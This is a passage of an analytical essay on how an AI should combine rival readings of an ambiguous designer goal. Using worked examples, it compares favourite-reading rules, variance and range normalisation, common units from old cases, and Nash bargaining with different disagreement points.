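By 2022 Gustafsson had found a different objection to the rule he had helped to defend, one that doesn't depend on counting or on comparing scales. Suppose the happiness AI has a credence of 0.5 in each reading and is about to read old design notes that will raise its credence in one reading to 0.6 and lower its credence in the other to 0.4. If its credence in reading 1 rises, the AI will choose between an option worth 5 on reading 1 and 1 on reading 2, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If its credence in reading 2 rises, it will face the same choice with the values for the two readings swapped.

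Under the favourite-reading rule, the AI rejects the compromise in both cases. If reading 1 is correct, there is a 0.6 chance that the notes favour it, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on reading 1. Always taking the compromise is worth 4. The calculation for reading 2 is the same. The AI therefore follows a plan that it can see is worse whichever reading is correct. The stakes here depend, oddly, on what the notes contain, but Gustafsson also constructs a more complicated case in which they don't.

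The AI could avoid the problem by settling on a plan before it reads the notes and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new evidence, and that there is no reason to give the moment before the notes arrive special authority over later moments.

Most alternatives to the rule have the same defect. Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option, the Borda count, range normalisation and variance normalisation all lead to the same plan if the agent applies them to the options available at the time. Schemes that treat readings as parties do little better. In a parliament that meets after the notes arrive, 60 delegates prefer the uneven option and the others have nothing to offer them in exchange, so the result is again 3.4. Nash's rule, with the lowest available values as the disagreement point, gives the uneven option a 60% chance each time. That plan is worth 3.64 on each reading,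 still below 4.

Adding the readings together at a fixed exchange rate never leads to such a plan, even if the rate is arbitrary. For that reason, Gustafsson tentatively concludes that adding may be the best approach, but leaves open whether it is irrational to be unsure between moral theories. So the strongest argument against the favourite-reading rule also applies to bargaining separately over each decision.

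### Asking what the goal meant

If old notes can change the AI's credences, the designers themselves may be able to settle which reading is correct. A goal has an author, who may still be available to answer questions and may have left other instructions or complaints about earlier versions. No author can settle whether a moral theory is correct in this way, since studying Kant more closely can show what he thought but not whether he was right. The correct reading of a goal, by contrast, is often just the one its author meant.

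When evidence about which reading is correct is easy to get, a bargain between readings would be absurd. Suppose the training photographs for an image classifier show only black cats and white dogs. The classifier could sort animals by colour or by species, and both methods fit every photograph. The two methods would disagree about a white cat, but anybody who knows what the classifier is for can say which label is correct, so there is no good reason to give the colour reading any share in the decision.

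Armstrong distinguishes cases like this, where people have a preference but haven't expressed it in enough detail, from cases where the preference itself is underdefined. If a robot has to put one Lego block on top of another and flips the block over instead, people can see the mistake, and more feedback will correct it. If the preference is underdefined, the agent needs some way to resolve the ambiguity as well as feedback. For example, people once cared a great deal about honour, which has since split into narrower ideas such as reputation and integrity. An author who never had to choose between reputation and integrity may not have meant either one in particular.

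A goal can be defined for a case even when the concept used to state it doesn't cover that case. The programmers who asked for diamond before anyone knew about neutrons had no opinion about carbon-14. But carbon-14 is radioactive, so if they wanted the diamond for jewellery, it fairly clearly should not count. An agent should therefore find out what the goal was for before concluding that the question has no answer.

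It may be hard to tell whether the author had a definite intention, because people usually answer a question even if they had no view beforehand. If there was one, the answers to different questions should tend to agree with each other and with older records. If the answers change with the wording or order of the questions, the author is probably making up their mind on the spot. Armstrong's worry about an agent that can predict the answers is also most serious in that case.

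When the agent only lacks evidence, a credence of 0.6 is an ordinary probability, and the agent can work out what it would gain by learning the truth. But if the concept is undefined, there is no truth to learn, and the "most probable" reading is only the one that fits best. The favourite-reading rule then loses much of its appeal, which was that it follows the reading most likely to be right. The case for compromise is strongest here, because no amount of asking would make compromise unnecessary.

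### A parliament that refuses to ask

Suppose there is a fact about what the designers meant, and the AI can learn it by asking one question, with no downside. If it asks, there is a 0.6 probability that it will do A and a 0.4 probability that it will do B. If its parliament has to choose between asking and doing C, the result depends on how the delegates calculate their prospects.

| | Value to reading 1's delegates | Value to reading 2's delegates |
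|---|---|---|
| Do C without asking | 8 | 6 |
| Ask, if delegates use the agent's probabilities | 6 | 4 |
| Ask, if delegates assume their own reading is correct | 10 | 10 |

If delegates care only about their own utilities and use the agent's probabilities, both groups prefer C when they compare the first two rows. The parliament therefore unanimously refuses a free answer.

This is a mistake for the agent. Asking gets it 10 whichever reading is correct. Doing C gets it 8 if reading 1 is correct and 6 if reading 2 is, for an expected value of 7.2. Asking is better under either reading, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the two readings sharing a common unit.

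A delegate for reading 1 should assume that reading 1 is correct. On that assumption, if the AI asks, the designers will confirm reading 1 and the AI will do A, which is worth 10. Reading 2's delegates can reason the same way about B, so both groups vote to ask. A delegate for reading 1 who expects only 6 from asking is partly counting a future in which the designers say they meant smiles, and judging it by clicks, even though clicks would not matter in that future.

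Gustafsson's argument about plans relies on the same step. The chance that the notes favour reading 1 is 0.5 overall, but 0.6 if reading 1 is correct. Gustafsson rejects using the overall chance throughout, because it would count against adding even where theories share a scale. Suppose two theories start with equal credence and the news raises one of them to 0.75. The agent then has two options. The first is worth 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the second is worth 2 and 6. Adding gives the first option 4 and the second 3. Whichever theory is correct, always choosing the first option is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4, and always choosing the second is worth 3. With the overall chance of 0.5, these values would be 3 and 4, so a sensible plan would look worse on both theories.

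Delegates who reason correctly may still disagree about whether to ask when the answer is unreliable. Suppose the answer identifies the correct reading with probability q, and the AI always acts on it. Each group then expects 10q from asking. Reading 2's delegates prefer asking to C if q is above 0.6, but reading 1's delegates prefer it only if q is above 0.8. Reading 1's delegates have less reason to object if the AI can still do C after hearing the answer.

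Plant favours bargaining between sub-agents but regards the value of moral information as an unsolved problem for that approach. When sub-agents disagree about whether to study ethics, as the philanthropist's do, Plant doesn't know what the whole agent would do. The opponents might block study, or the supporters might study in their own share of the time. Patrick Kaczmarek suggested to Plant that each sub-agent would also look for non-moral facts that could persuade the others to support what it already wants. In a table comparing the methods, Plant gives adding a tick for its treatment of moral information, and gives bargaining and My Favourite Theory question marks.

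My Favourite Theory deserves its question mark because an agent that follows its favourite reading has little reason to check whether that reading is correct. If the happiness AI judges everything by reading 1, it already expects 10 from A. Asking is also worth 10, even if the AI assumes that the designers will confirm reading 1, so it has no reason to give up anything for the answer. If the agent adds across readings instead, free and conclusive information is worth having whatever units it chooses, because the agent can then do as well as possible on whichever reading is correct.

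As a remedy, Plant tentatively suggests including some undecided sub-agents, who would value information because it helps them form a view. An undecided delegate in the AI's parliament would vote to ask, but it is unclear how many seats such delegates should have. They may also be unnecessary, because a delegate who is certain of a theory should expect honest study to support it, so certainty alone gives her no reason to oppose study. She opposes it only if she wants to keep her share of the resources whether or not her theory is true.

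## Where a common unit comes from, and what disturbs it

An agent that has run out of useful questions has to combine the remaining readings of its goal, and it can add them only if they share a unit. Readings of one goal agree on every old case, which gives them a basis for a common unit, whereas two moral theories may have none. For example, the happiness AI has met many people who smiled and clicked "happy", and many who did neither. Every reading of the form αc + (1 − α)s gives 1 to the first outcome and 0 to the second, so the gap between them could serve as a unit for all the readings.

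The agent then has nothing left to normalise. If the numbers in the table of four options count clicks and smiles per ten people, both columns already use this unit, so the agent should multiply reading 2's column by k = 1, and C wins with 7.2, ahead of N with 6.2. The unit also lets the agent handle an endless supply of readings by working out the credence-weighted average of their values of α, because the credence-weighted sum of the readings is itself a reading with that average as its α.

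### Agreement on old cases

Andrew Sepielli proposed something similar for moral theories in 2009. As Tarsney (2018) explains in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Sepielli looked for a set of options on which two theories agree about the ratios between value differences. For example, both might hold that the step from a to b is twice as large as the step from b to c. Sepielli inferred that each step is equally large on both theories, so they share a "background ranking" and therefore a unit. William MacAskill objected that two theories may share several such sets, and that different sets can give different units. Sepielli dropped the proposal in 2010 for the same reason.

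*Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with two patients, Annie and Betty, who will each live nine more years if they get a drug. Utilitarianism counts the years. Prioritarianism, in this version, takes the square root of each person's total. If both patients are 16, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If both are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one unit equals about 16.5. (The book rounds the gain to 0.5 and gets 18.)

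The theories agree that, at either age, saving both patients is twice as good as saving one. They disagree about how saving a 16-year-old compares with saving a 64-year-old, so no single unit fits both ages. Readings that reproduce the original utility function on every old outcome cannot disagree in this way. Suppose u₂(x) = a·u₁(x) + b for every old outcome x, where a is positive. Then any two old outcomes that differ in utility give the same exchange rate, a, and the agent can divide reading 2's utilities by a. MacAskill's objection applies only to readings that agree within each of several groups of old cases but disagree about how the groups compare.

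Equal numbers in two theories might still stand for different amounts of value, so Tarsney looks for a reason to think they stand for the same amount. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is. She can use units of pleasure to measure value under both of her theories. If p is her credence that only pleasure matters, an option is worth its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty, with beauty converted into pleasure at the rate set by the theory that values both. This works because her theories give the same account of why pleasure matters. Tarsney grants that it might fail if she accepted one theory only on the assumption that value is objective, and the other only on the assumption that value depends on what people care about. Both theories would still value pleasure, but she would have no reason to think that they valued it equally.

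The happiness AI has a good reason for its match, because the designers wrote down one reward for one event and every reading is an attempt to interpret that reward. This reason doesn't apply if the readings come from separate sources, as they did for Aboodi's man torn between Singer and Ross.

### When agreement is too weak

Designers often say which outcomes are better without saying by how much. Suppose three old outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 on reading 1, and 0, 1 and 4 on reading 2. Both readings rank the outcomes in the same order. If the agent matches the readings on the step from the worst outcome to the middle one, k is 1 and it chooses C. If it matches them on the step from the middle outcome to the best, k is 1/3 and it chooses A. People's choices between lotteries would distinguish the readings, because a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes is as good as the middle one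 on reading 1 and better on reading 2. If the old evidence included such choices, at least one of the readings would fit it badly.

The fit may also be noisy, since smiles matched clicks almost perfectly in training, but not quite. Suppose that smiles and clicks have the same spread over the old cases and a correlation of r. When the agent predicts smiles from clicks, each extra click goes with r extra smiles, which suggests that k is 1/r. When it predicts clicks from smiles, each extra smile goes with r extra clicks, which suggests that k is r. With a correlation of 0.9, k could be anything from 0.9 to 1.11. This hardly matters in the example, because C is best for any k between 0.5 and 2.25, and so would still be best with any correlation above 0.5.

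An agent can often manage with a rough unit. Tarsney describes Simone, who is torn between utilitarianism and a view that gives double weight to people below some threshold of well-being. That view might value the badly off more than utilitarianism does, or the well off less, and it may not specify which. Tarsney thinks the view plausibly gives the badly off at least as much weight as utilitarianism does, and the well off no more. The exchange rate then lies between 1 and 2, which is enough to settle many of Simone's decisions. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) developed a general model of such rough comparisons between people and found that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a relatively small set.

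A common unit is harder to find when the evidence conflicts even on the old cases. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers a woman called Alice who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her habits will be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong. The standard Bayesian method of multiplying the two likelihoods does not help, because every candidate reward function is very unlikely given one source or the other. Earlier researchers often chose the missing unit by hand, as a constant by which they multiplied one learned reward before adding it to the other.

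Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare behaviour instead. Their program simulates agents that pursue each reward, mixes the resulting behaviour in a random proportion, and finds a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this many times produces a probability distribution over rewards. They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen where a robot can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or toast. They set the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake between 0.01 and 0.7. The sensible plan is to make dough, which is useful for both, and then stop. Of the seven methods they compared, theirs and a variant of it were the least likely to make the robot favour toast just because its reward was larger, although both sometimes left the robot doing nothing.

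This reduces the influence of scale but doesn't eliminate it, because the simulated agents make more mistakes when little reward is at stake, so a very small reward produces nearly random behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also point out that two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment may produce different behaviour in another. Their method therefore suits a robot that stays in the same kitchen better than an agent whose readings have started to diverge in new cases.

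### Values outside the old range

Even exact agreement on the old cases may not help with new ones. If the happiness AI has only dealt with one person at a time, the readings that count average and total happiness share a clear unit, but the total reading can dominate later decisions, as it did in Armstrong's empty universe. In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness starts at 1, the policy loses half a unit on the average reading and gains 6 billion units on the total reading. Hedden calculates that someone who weights each reading by her confidence in it and adds the results on this scale must support the policy unless she is over 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

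Hedden thinks this is crazy, and sees it as a reason to doubt that the two views are comparable at all. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord studied such cases in 2017 and, according to *Moral Uncertainty*, were inclined to accept the conclusion. Armstrong's 2018 post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* contains a more extreme case, a theory that multiplies average happiness by two to the power of the population. For a population of 10,000, that factor has more than 3,000 digits. The factor is only two when there is one person, so a reading like this could fit every old single-person case once the agent allowed for the doubling.

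An agent can accept that rival readings share a common unit and still object to summing their values in it. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord allow that all theories might agree about the difference between two options in some uncontroversial decision, and so be truly comparable. They suggest that an agent might rescale the theories anyway, to stop those with enormous stakes from having too much influence. This is reasonable, but an agent whose readings have a clear common unit can't justify normalisation by saying that no comparison exists, and needs a separate reason to ignore the unit.

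Another idea is to base the unit on small present gains. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed giving an extra dollar the same value on every theory. A theory on which money hardly matters would then get an enormous weight, so the commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small slice of everything the agent owns. Armstrong replied that the value of one more dollar reflects only a theory's local properties, so very similar theories could get very different weights. The commenter then found a further problem when utility on a theory is the logarithm of the money spent on it. The less money the theory gets, the more another dollar is worth, so the agent divides by a larger number and the theory's weight falls. The theory then gets even less money, and in the limit none. The commenter still considered the method sane for learning what someone values, though not for moral uncertainty.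 An agent could avoid this problem by measuring the value of a dollar once, at its old level of spending, and keeping that figure.

### An option nobody would choose

If the old cases provide no unit, the agent can fall back on normalising by spread. It then has to choose which options to include when it measures the spread, and that choice can change what it does. Suppose the happiness AI notices a fifth option, D, worth −90 on reading 1 and 0 on reading 2. C and N are both better than D on both readings, so there is no reason to choose D.

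On reading 1, the average of the five utilities is −13.4 and the squared distances from it add up to 7,391.2. A fifth of this is about 1,478, so the standard deviation is about 38.4, up from 3.77. On reading 2, the average is 4.8, the squared distances add up to 84.8, and the standard deviation is about 4.12, up from 3.74. The range on reading 1 rises from 10 to 100, while the range on reading 2 stays at 10. Dividing each reading's utilities by its standard deviation or its range, then weighting by credence, gives the following totals.

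| Option | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Total with variance normalisation | Total with range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| N | 5 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| D | −90 | 0 | −1.40 | −0.54 |

Both methods now choose B, although it is the worst option apart from D on reading 1, which has a credence of 0.6. The differences between the other options on reading 1 are tiny compared with −90, so they hardly affect the totals. Mean-to-maximum and mean-difference normalisation also pick B. If D were worth −20 on reading 1 instead of −90, variance and range normalisation would both choose N, so the mere possibility of a blunder can bring back paralysis.

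With the unit from the old cases, D scores −54 and C still wins with 7.2. Armstrong's 2019 method, which measures each reading's gain over a random dictator, still chooses C. D is not the best option on any reading, so the random dictator never picks it.

Before D appeared, all the methods agreed on C because the two readings were almost mirror images of each other, a symmetry that D destroys. Armstrong notes that when the situation is exactly symmetrical, every method that normalises each reading separately gives the same recommendation.

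Some dependence on other options is unavoidable if the unit comes from the options themselves. Armstrong observes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation can be independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one reading dictate the choice or sometimes passes up a Pareto improvement. To see why, take two equally probable readings, with A better on reading 1 and B better on reading 2. If these are the only options, a method that treats the readings alike must rank A and B equally. If other options can't affect that comparison, A and B remain equal whatever else becomes available. Now add B⁺, slightly better than B on both readings but still worse than A on reading 1. The same reasoning makes A and B⁺ equal, so B and B⁺ must be equal too, even though B⁺ is better on both readings. An outside unit avoids this because, measured in that unit, the difference between A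 and B can be larger on one reading than on the other.

This argument does not justify the effect of D. People may reasonably disagree about whether a good option that was not chosen should affect a compromise, but it is much harder to see why an option worse than C on both readings should count against C.

### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Suppose D is unavailable again, but the AI can carry out A in 50 ways that all produce the same clicks and smiles, and the same is true of C. B and N can each be done in only one way. Almost all the options are now versions of A or C, which differ by 2 on reading 1 and by 6 on reading 2. The standard deviations are about 1.38 and 3.09, so variance normalisation gives reading 2 less than half its previous weight relative to reading 1, and the AI picks A.

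*Moral Uncertainty* deals with duplicates by adding a *measure*, which assigns each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If A has a quarter of the total, its 50 versions share that quarter, and the variance stays the same however finely the agent divides A. A measure also lets the agent calculate a variance over infinitely many options, and for some theories with no best or worst option. But someone has to decide that A gets a quarter. An agent that treats the 50 versions as separate options of equal size is also using a measure, one that leads it to choose A.

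Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the agent's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities it would give to different options before learning anything. Its current probabilities would be a poor choice because they change whenever it learns something or makes a decision, and the unit would change with them. The agent might choose one option and then, under the new unit, wish it had chosen another. The fundamental prior stays fixed, but it is awkward to use when the agent has just changed its model of the world. The original probabilities may cover only options described in the old model's terms, in which case they need translating too.

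Irrelevant details of the world, like the colour of Armstrong's distant star, cause a similar problem by adding plans. A companion post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*, gives weak and strong versions of the requirement that such details make no difference. The weak version covers only details that the agent will notice however things turn out. Variance normalisation meets it, because the added plans shrink every reading's standard deviation by the same factor. It fails the strong version, where the agent notices the detail only in some situations.

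Armstrong's results for the five methods are as follows. Mean-to-minimum is the method that Amartya Sen mentioned.

| Normalisation | Same scale for a utility function and its opposite | Ignores duplicates | Ignores irrelevant details (weak) | Ignores irrelevant details (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-to-maximum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-to-minimum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
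| Mean-difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Range normalisation passes every test because it depends only on the best and worst plans. That is also why D could distort its results so badly, no matter how unlikely the agent is to consider D.

### Available options or all possible options

The agent could measure the spread over the options available in the current decision (a *narrow* method) or over all the options it might ever face (a *broad* method). In 2020, MacAskill and Ord preferred a broad method in their paper with Cotton-Barratt and tentatively preferred a narrow one in *Moral Uncertainty*, written with Krister Bykvist.

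The paper mainly argues that some decisions matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. A narrow method cannot represent this difference because it makes the theories' spreads equal in every decision. The paper also proves that every narrow method sometimes produces cycles across decisions, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

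The book's case for narrow methods is mostly practical. A person usually knows roughly which options she has, but has little idea where they fall among all conceivable options. The paper concedes that broad methods are hard to use, but replies that it is describing the correct choice, not a procedure for finding it. This doesn't help an agent that has to calculate an answer. On stakes, the book relies on its defence of equal say, which is that truly incomparable theories cannot differ in their stakes. That defence fails for readings with a common unit from the old cases, because we can use the unit to tell when more is at stake on one reading than on the other.

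Broad methods don't solve the problem of D either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the best choice shouldn't depend on whether the set of all possible options includes some clearly inferior one. Suppose the agent gives D a small share of the measure and divides the rest equally among the other four options. Under variance normalisation, the agent picks C only if D's share is below about 0.6%. Between 0.6% and 2.1% it does nothing, and above 2.1% it picks B. It is hard to imagine what could justify setting D's share at 0.5% instead of 1%. Range normalisation is even more sensitive, since it chooses B however small D's share is.

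For readings of a goal, the old cases are a better set to use. If two readings agree exactly on those cases, they have the same range, variance and mean difference there, so every method gives the unit that the old cases already provided. If the agreement is noisy, the methods will give slightly different units, but a new option like D can't change them.

### Measuring spread on the Pareto frontier

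An agent without usable old cases could leave out options like D. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring variance only over the Pareto frontier. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* also mentions the idea that removing options outside the frontier should leave the normalisation unchanged. In the happiness example, the frontier options are A, B, C and N, so the standard deviations return to 3.77 and 3.74 and the agent chooses C.

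In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and has received four applications. He is torn between a form of utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
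| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two views equal credence. With only the other three applications on his desk, variance and range normalisation both favour eradicating the disease. Adding the rat research makes both favour cash transfers, because normalisation then shrinks the differences among the other applications on the view that counts animals. The rat research should not affect his choice among the others, since it is worse than cash transfers and disease eradication on both views. If he measures the spread over the frontier alone, he funds eradication with or without the rat research.

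Bargaining can have the same problem. Nash's rule doesn't rescale anything, but it needs a disagreement point, and an inferior option can change that point. Suppose Abdullah sets it at the lowest value of any application on each view. Without the rat research, the point is (10, 0), and eradication wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, while cash and leaflets score 0. With the rat research, the point is (−50, 0). Cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication scores 65 × 9 = 585, so the rule switches to cash, just as adding did. The happiness AI would make the same mistake, because Nash's rule selects B when D is included in the calculation of the lowest values.

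Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommend a matching repair, taking the lowest values only over the frontier. The point then stays at (10, 0) whether or not anyone proposes the rat research, and Abdullah funds eradication. They conclude that bargaining and adding are roughly equal in this respect, since both need a sensible choice of which options to count and both work once that choice is made.

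Duplicates still affect variance normalisation after this repair, because A and C are both on the frontier and so are all their copies. Neither duplicates nor inferior options affect range normalisation over the frontier, so it is the most stable of these methods when there are no old cases to use.

The repair also depends on whether an option lies exactly on the frontier. Suppose D is still worth −90 on reading 1 but is worth 10.1 on reading 2, which is 0.1 more than B. D is now the best option on reading 2, so it belongs to the frontier and the agent has to count it. The repair then fails, because range and variance normalisation over the frontier both choose B again, as does Nash's rule with the lowest frontier values as the disagreement point. If the agent instead uses the unit from the old cases, this version of D scores about −50 and the agent still chooses C.

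## Whether bargaining avoids paralysis without giving way to extreme readings

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), a paper on how an arbitrator should combine people's preferences, each person falls back on their own outside option if the group fails to agree. Readings of a goal have no outside options, so someone has to choose their disagreement point.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the same gap in machine learning, where a system that pursues several objectives needs a fallback value for each, which the designer "usually leaves implicit". *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), which uses the product of gains as a model of compromise, treats the disagreement point as a sort of null action and argues that assigning utilities to it is not much different from assigning them to any other action. That may be true of assigning the utilities, but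 choosing a null action as the disagreement point can by itself determine the outcome of the bargain.

The disagreement point rules out any agreement that would leave some party worse off than disagreement would. It also affects bargaining strength because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, a party that gains little from agreement has a stronger position.

### Three disagreement points and a compromise between them

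Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's candidates include doing nothing, the lowest values on the Pareto frontier, and the random-dictator point. The table applies each to the happiness AI's four options, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. It also adds a point halfway between the first two candidates.

| Disagreement point | Value on reading 1 | Value on reading 2 | Nash's rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing (N) | 5 | 8 | N |
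| Lowest values on the frontier | 0 | 0 | C |
| Random-dictator point | 6 | 4 | C |
| Halfway between the first two | 2.5 | 4 | C with probability 0.87, N with probability 0.13 |

If N is the disagreement point, the agent may leave it only for a Pareto improvement. No option or lottery over options is a Pareto improvement on N, so the agent does nothing, as it would under the veto rule.

This happens whenever N lies on the Pareto frontier or, equivalently, whenever some choice of unit would make N the best option when the agent adds the readings, as some units do in the example. An agent that bargains from N is therefore paralysed if even one exchange rate between the readings, however odd, would make doing nothing the best option.

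The other two candidates avoid paralysis here. With the random-dictator point, C gains 2 on both readings, and N is ineligible because it is worth 5 on reading 1, where the point is worth 6.

Paralysis returns gradually as the disagreement point moves in a straight line from (0, 0) towards N. For the first 42% of the way, the agent still always does C. Halfway along, it does nothing 13% of the time, and 90% of the way along, this rises to 83%. A designer who wants a little caution could choose a point on this line, but would need a reason to choose that point over the others.

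Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random-dictator point is undefined when a reading has several equally good favourites that differ in value on another reading. Suppose the happiness AI finds a second way to produce ten clicks, which also produces four smiles. The random-dictator point is then worth 4 on reading 2 if reading 1's dictator picks A, and 6.4 if it picks the new option. Under Nash's rule, the agent always acts if the value is 4. If it is 6.4, C is no longer good enough on reading 2, and the agent does nothing 39% of the time. Adding the new option may therefore make the agent more passive, even though the option is better than A for smiles and no worse for clicks.

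If there are only two options, each the favourite of one reading, the random-dictator point is already on the frontier and Nash's rule cannot improve on it. Greaves describes someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. With the random-dictator point as the disagreement point, she should eat meat with probability 0.9, so she avoids paralysis only by gambling on an act that may be seriously wrong.

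### When a lottery gets past the veto

A veto over single options is stricter than a veto over lotteries. Suppose doing nothing were worth 6 on reading 1 and 6.5 on reading 2, instead of 5 and 8. The veto rule would still block A, B and C, since each is worth less than this on one of the readings. But a lottery with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of B is worth

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 on reading 1,

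0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 on reading 2.

Any chance of B between 12.5% and 25% would be acceptable on both readings. Nash's rule selects 17.5%, which is worth 6.6 on one reading and 6.7 on the other. Both values are higher than those for doing nothing, so the agent is free to act.

The agent has to commit to the result of the lottery before drawing it. C is worth 6 on reading 2, which is less than the 6.5 for doing nothing, and B is worth 0 on reading 1. Each outcome is worse than doing nothing according to one of the readings, so an agent that applied the veto again after the draw would end up doing nothing.

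Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid randomness by taking the option with the highest probability. This doesn't help either, because it selects C, which fails the veto.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) also notes that Nash's rule conflicts with expected utility theory when it ranks a lottery above every one of the lottery's possible outcomes. Switching to another bargaining rule may not remove the conflict. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* finds that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is also inconsistent with expected utility theory, as is any bargaining rule that imposes a certain kind of symmetry between the parties before chance events are resolved.

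Lotteries cannot prevent paralysis if some reading ranks doing nothing above every other option. Suppose the AI gives a credence of 0.001 to a third reading, on which the designers mainly wanted people left alone. On this reading, N is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. Any lottery that might lead to action is worth less than 1, so with N as the disagreement point, the AI does nothing, even though it is 99.9% confident that this reading is wrong.

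The other disagreement points give the third reading much less influence. The AI takes no action about 1% of the time with the lowest frontier values, and about 0.3% of the time with the random-dictator point. So, depending on the disagreement point, a rule meant to protect every reading can let the least probable one determine what the AI does.

### What the agent gives up by acting

If the agent switches from N to C, reading 2's value falls from 8 to 6. If reading 2 is correct, people will smile less than if the designers had never switched the AI on. With N as the disagreement point, that could not happen in expectation.

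Someone who favours caution can argue that this guarantee is worth some paralysis when the harm would be permanent. An agent that waits can usually act later, once it knows more, but an agent cannot bring back a patient it has killed or a species it has wiped out. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the credences, which may be badly wrong just after the agent has changed its model of the world. And the people whom the agent would harm may well have a right to be left as well off as before, even though a reading has no such right.

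There are good replies to this. If waiting keeps options open, that is an advantage of N on every reading, and the utilities should already include it. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a doctor hesitates until her patient dies. The veto protects readings on which action does harm, but gives no comparable protection to readings on which inaction does. In the example, staying at N instead of choosing C lowers utility by 3 on reading 1, the more probable reading.

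A narrower veto seems more defensible than either extreme. The agent could first exclude any option that does grave and permanent harm on a reading with at least, say, 1% credence, and then bargain over the remaining options with the random-dictator point as the disagreement point. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as grave and where to set the threshold. If every option, including doing nothing, did such harm on some reading above the threshold, the agent would need another rule.

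### How an improbable reading can win

An *extreme reading* is an improbable one that could steer the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so even her small credence in insect sentience leads her to devote almost all her time and money to a project she is almost sure is worthless. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar donor, who is very confident in a charity that saves children from malaria but has a tiny credence in a religion according to which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation.

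However, it seems right for improbable theories to have some influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that someone almost certain of consequentialism may still be right to balk at killing one person for a somewhat greater good, because they have a small credence that killing is forbidden.

Nash's rule resists extreme readings in one respect, since multiplying all of a reading's utilities by a billion does not change the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues rely on this when they argue that bargaining does not give way to extreme readings. But an improbable reading can still win if the disagreement point is very bad according to the probable one.

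To find out when, suppose A and B are the only options, with A better on reading 1 and B better on reading 2. Let p₁ and p₂ be the credences and d₁ and d₂ the values of the disagreement point. Nash's rule maximises the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Moving a little probability from A to B reduces the gain on reading 1 and increases it on reading 2. The agent chooses B for certain if this shift still raises the sum when B's probability is already close to 1. At that point the gains are u₁(B) − d₁ and u₂(B) − d₂, so the condition is

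p₂·(u₂(B) − u₂(A))/(u₂(B) − d₂) > p₁·(u₁(A) − u₁(B))/(u₁(B) − d₁).

Rearranging gives the condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state:

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B))/(u₁(B) − d₁)] · [(u₂(B) − d₂)/(u₂(B) − u₂(A))].

If d₁ is far below both options, the first factor on the right is tiny, and even a small credence in reading 2 is enough.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 in reading 1 and 0.01 in reading 2. A is worth (10, 0), B is worth (0, 10) and the disagreement point is (−2000, −1). The left side of the condition is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the right side is (10/2000) × (11/10) = 0.0055. The condition holds, so the agent does B for certain, although it is 99% confident in a reading on which A is better.

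This is because Nash's rule responds to proportional changes in the gains. Choosing B instead of A reduces the gain on reading 1 by only 0.5%, from 2010 to 2000, but raises the gain on reading 2 from 1 to 11. The next table keeps the disagreement point at −1 on reading 2 and varies its value on reading 1.

| Disagreement value on reading 1 | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 100% | 0% |
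| −100 | 99% | 1% |
| −500 | 59% | 41% |
| −1000 | 9% | 91% |
| −2000 | 0% | 100% |

B receives some probability when the value on reading 1 falls below −89, and all of it when the value falls below −1089.

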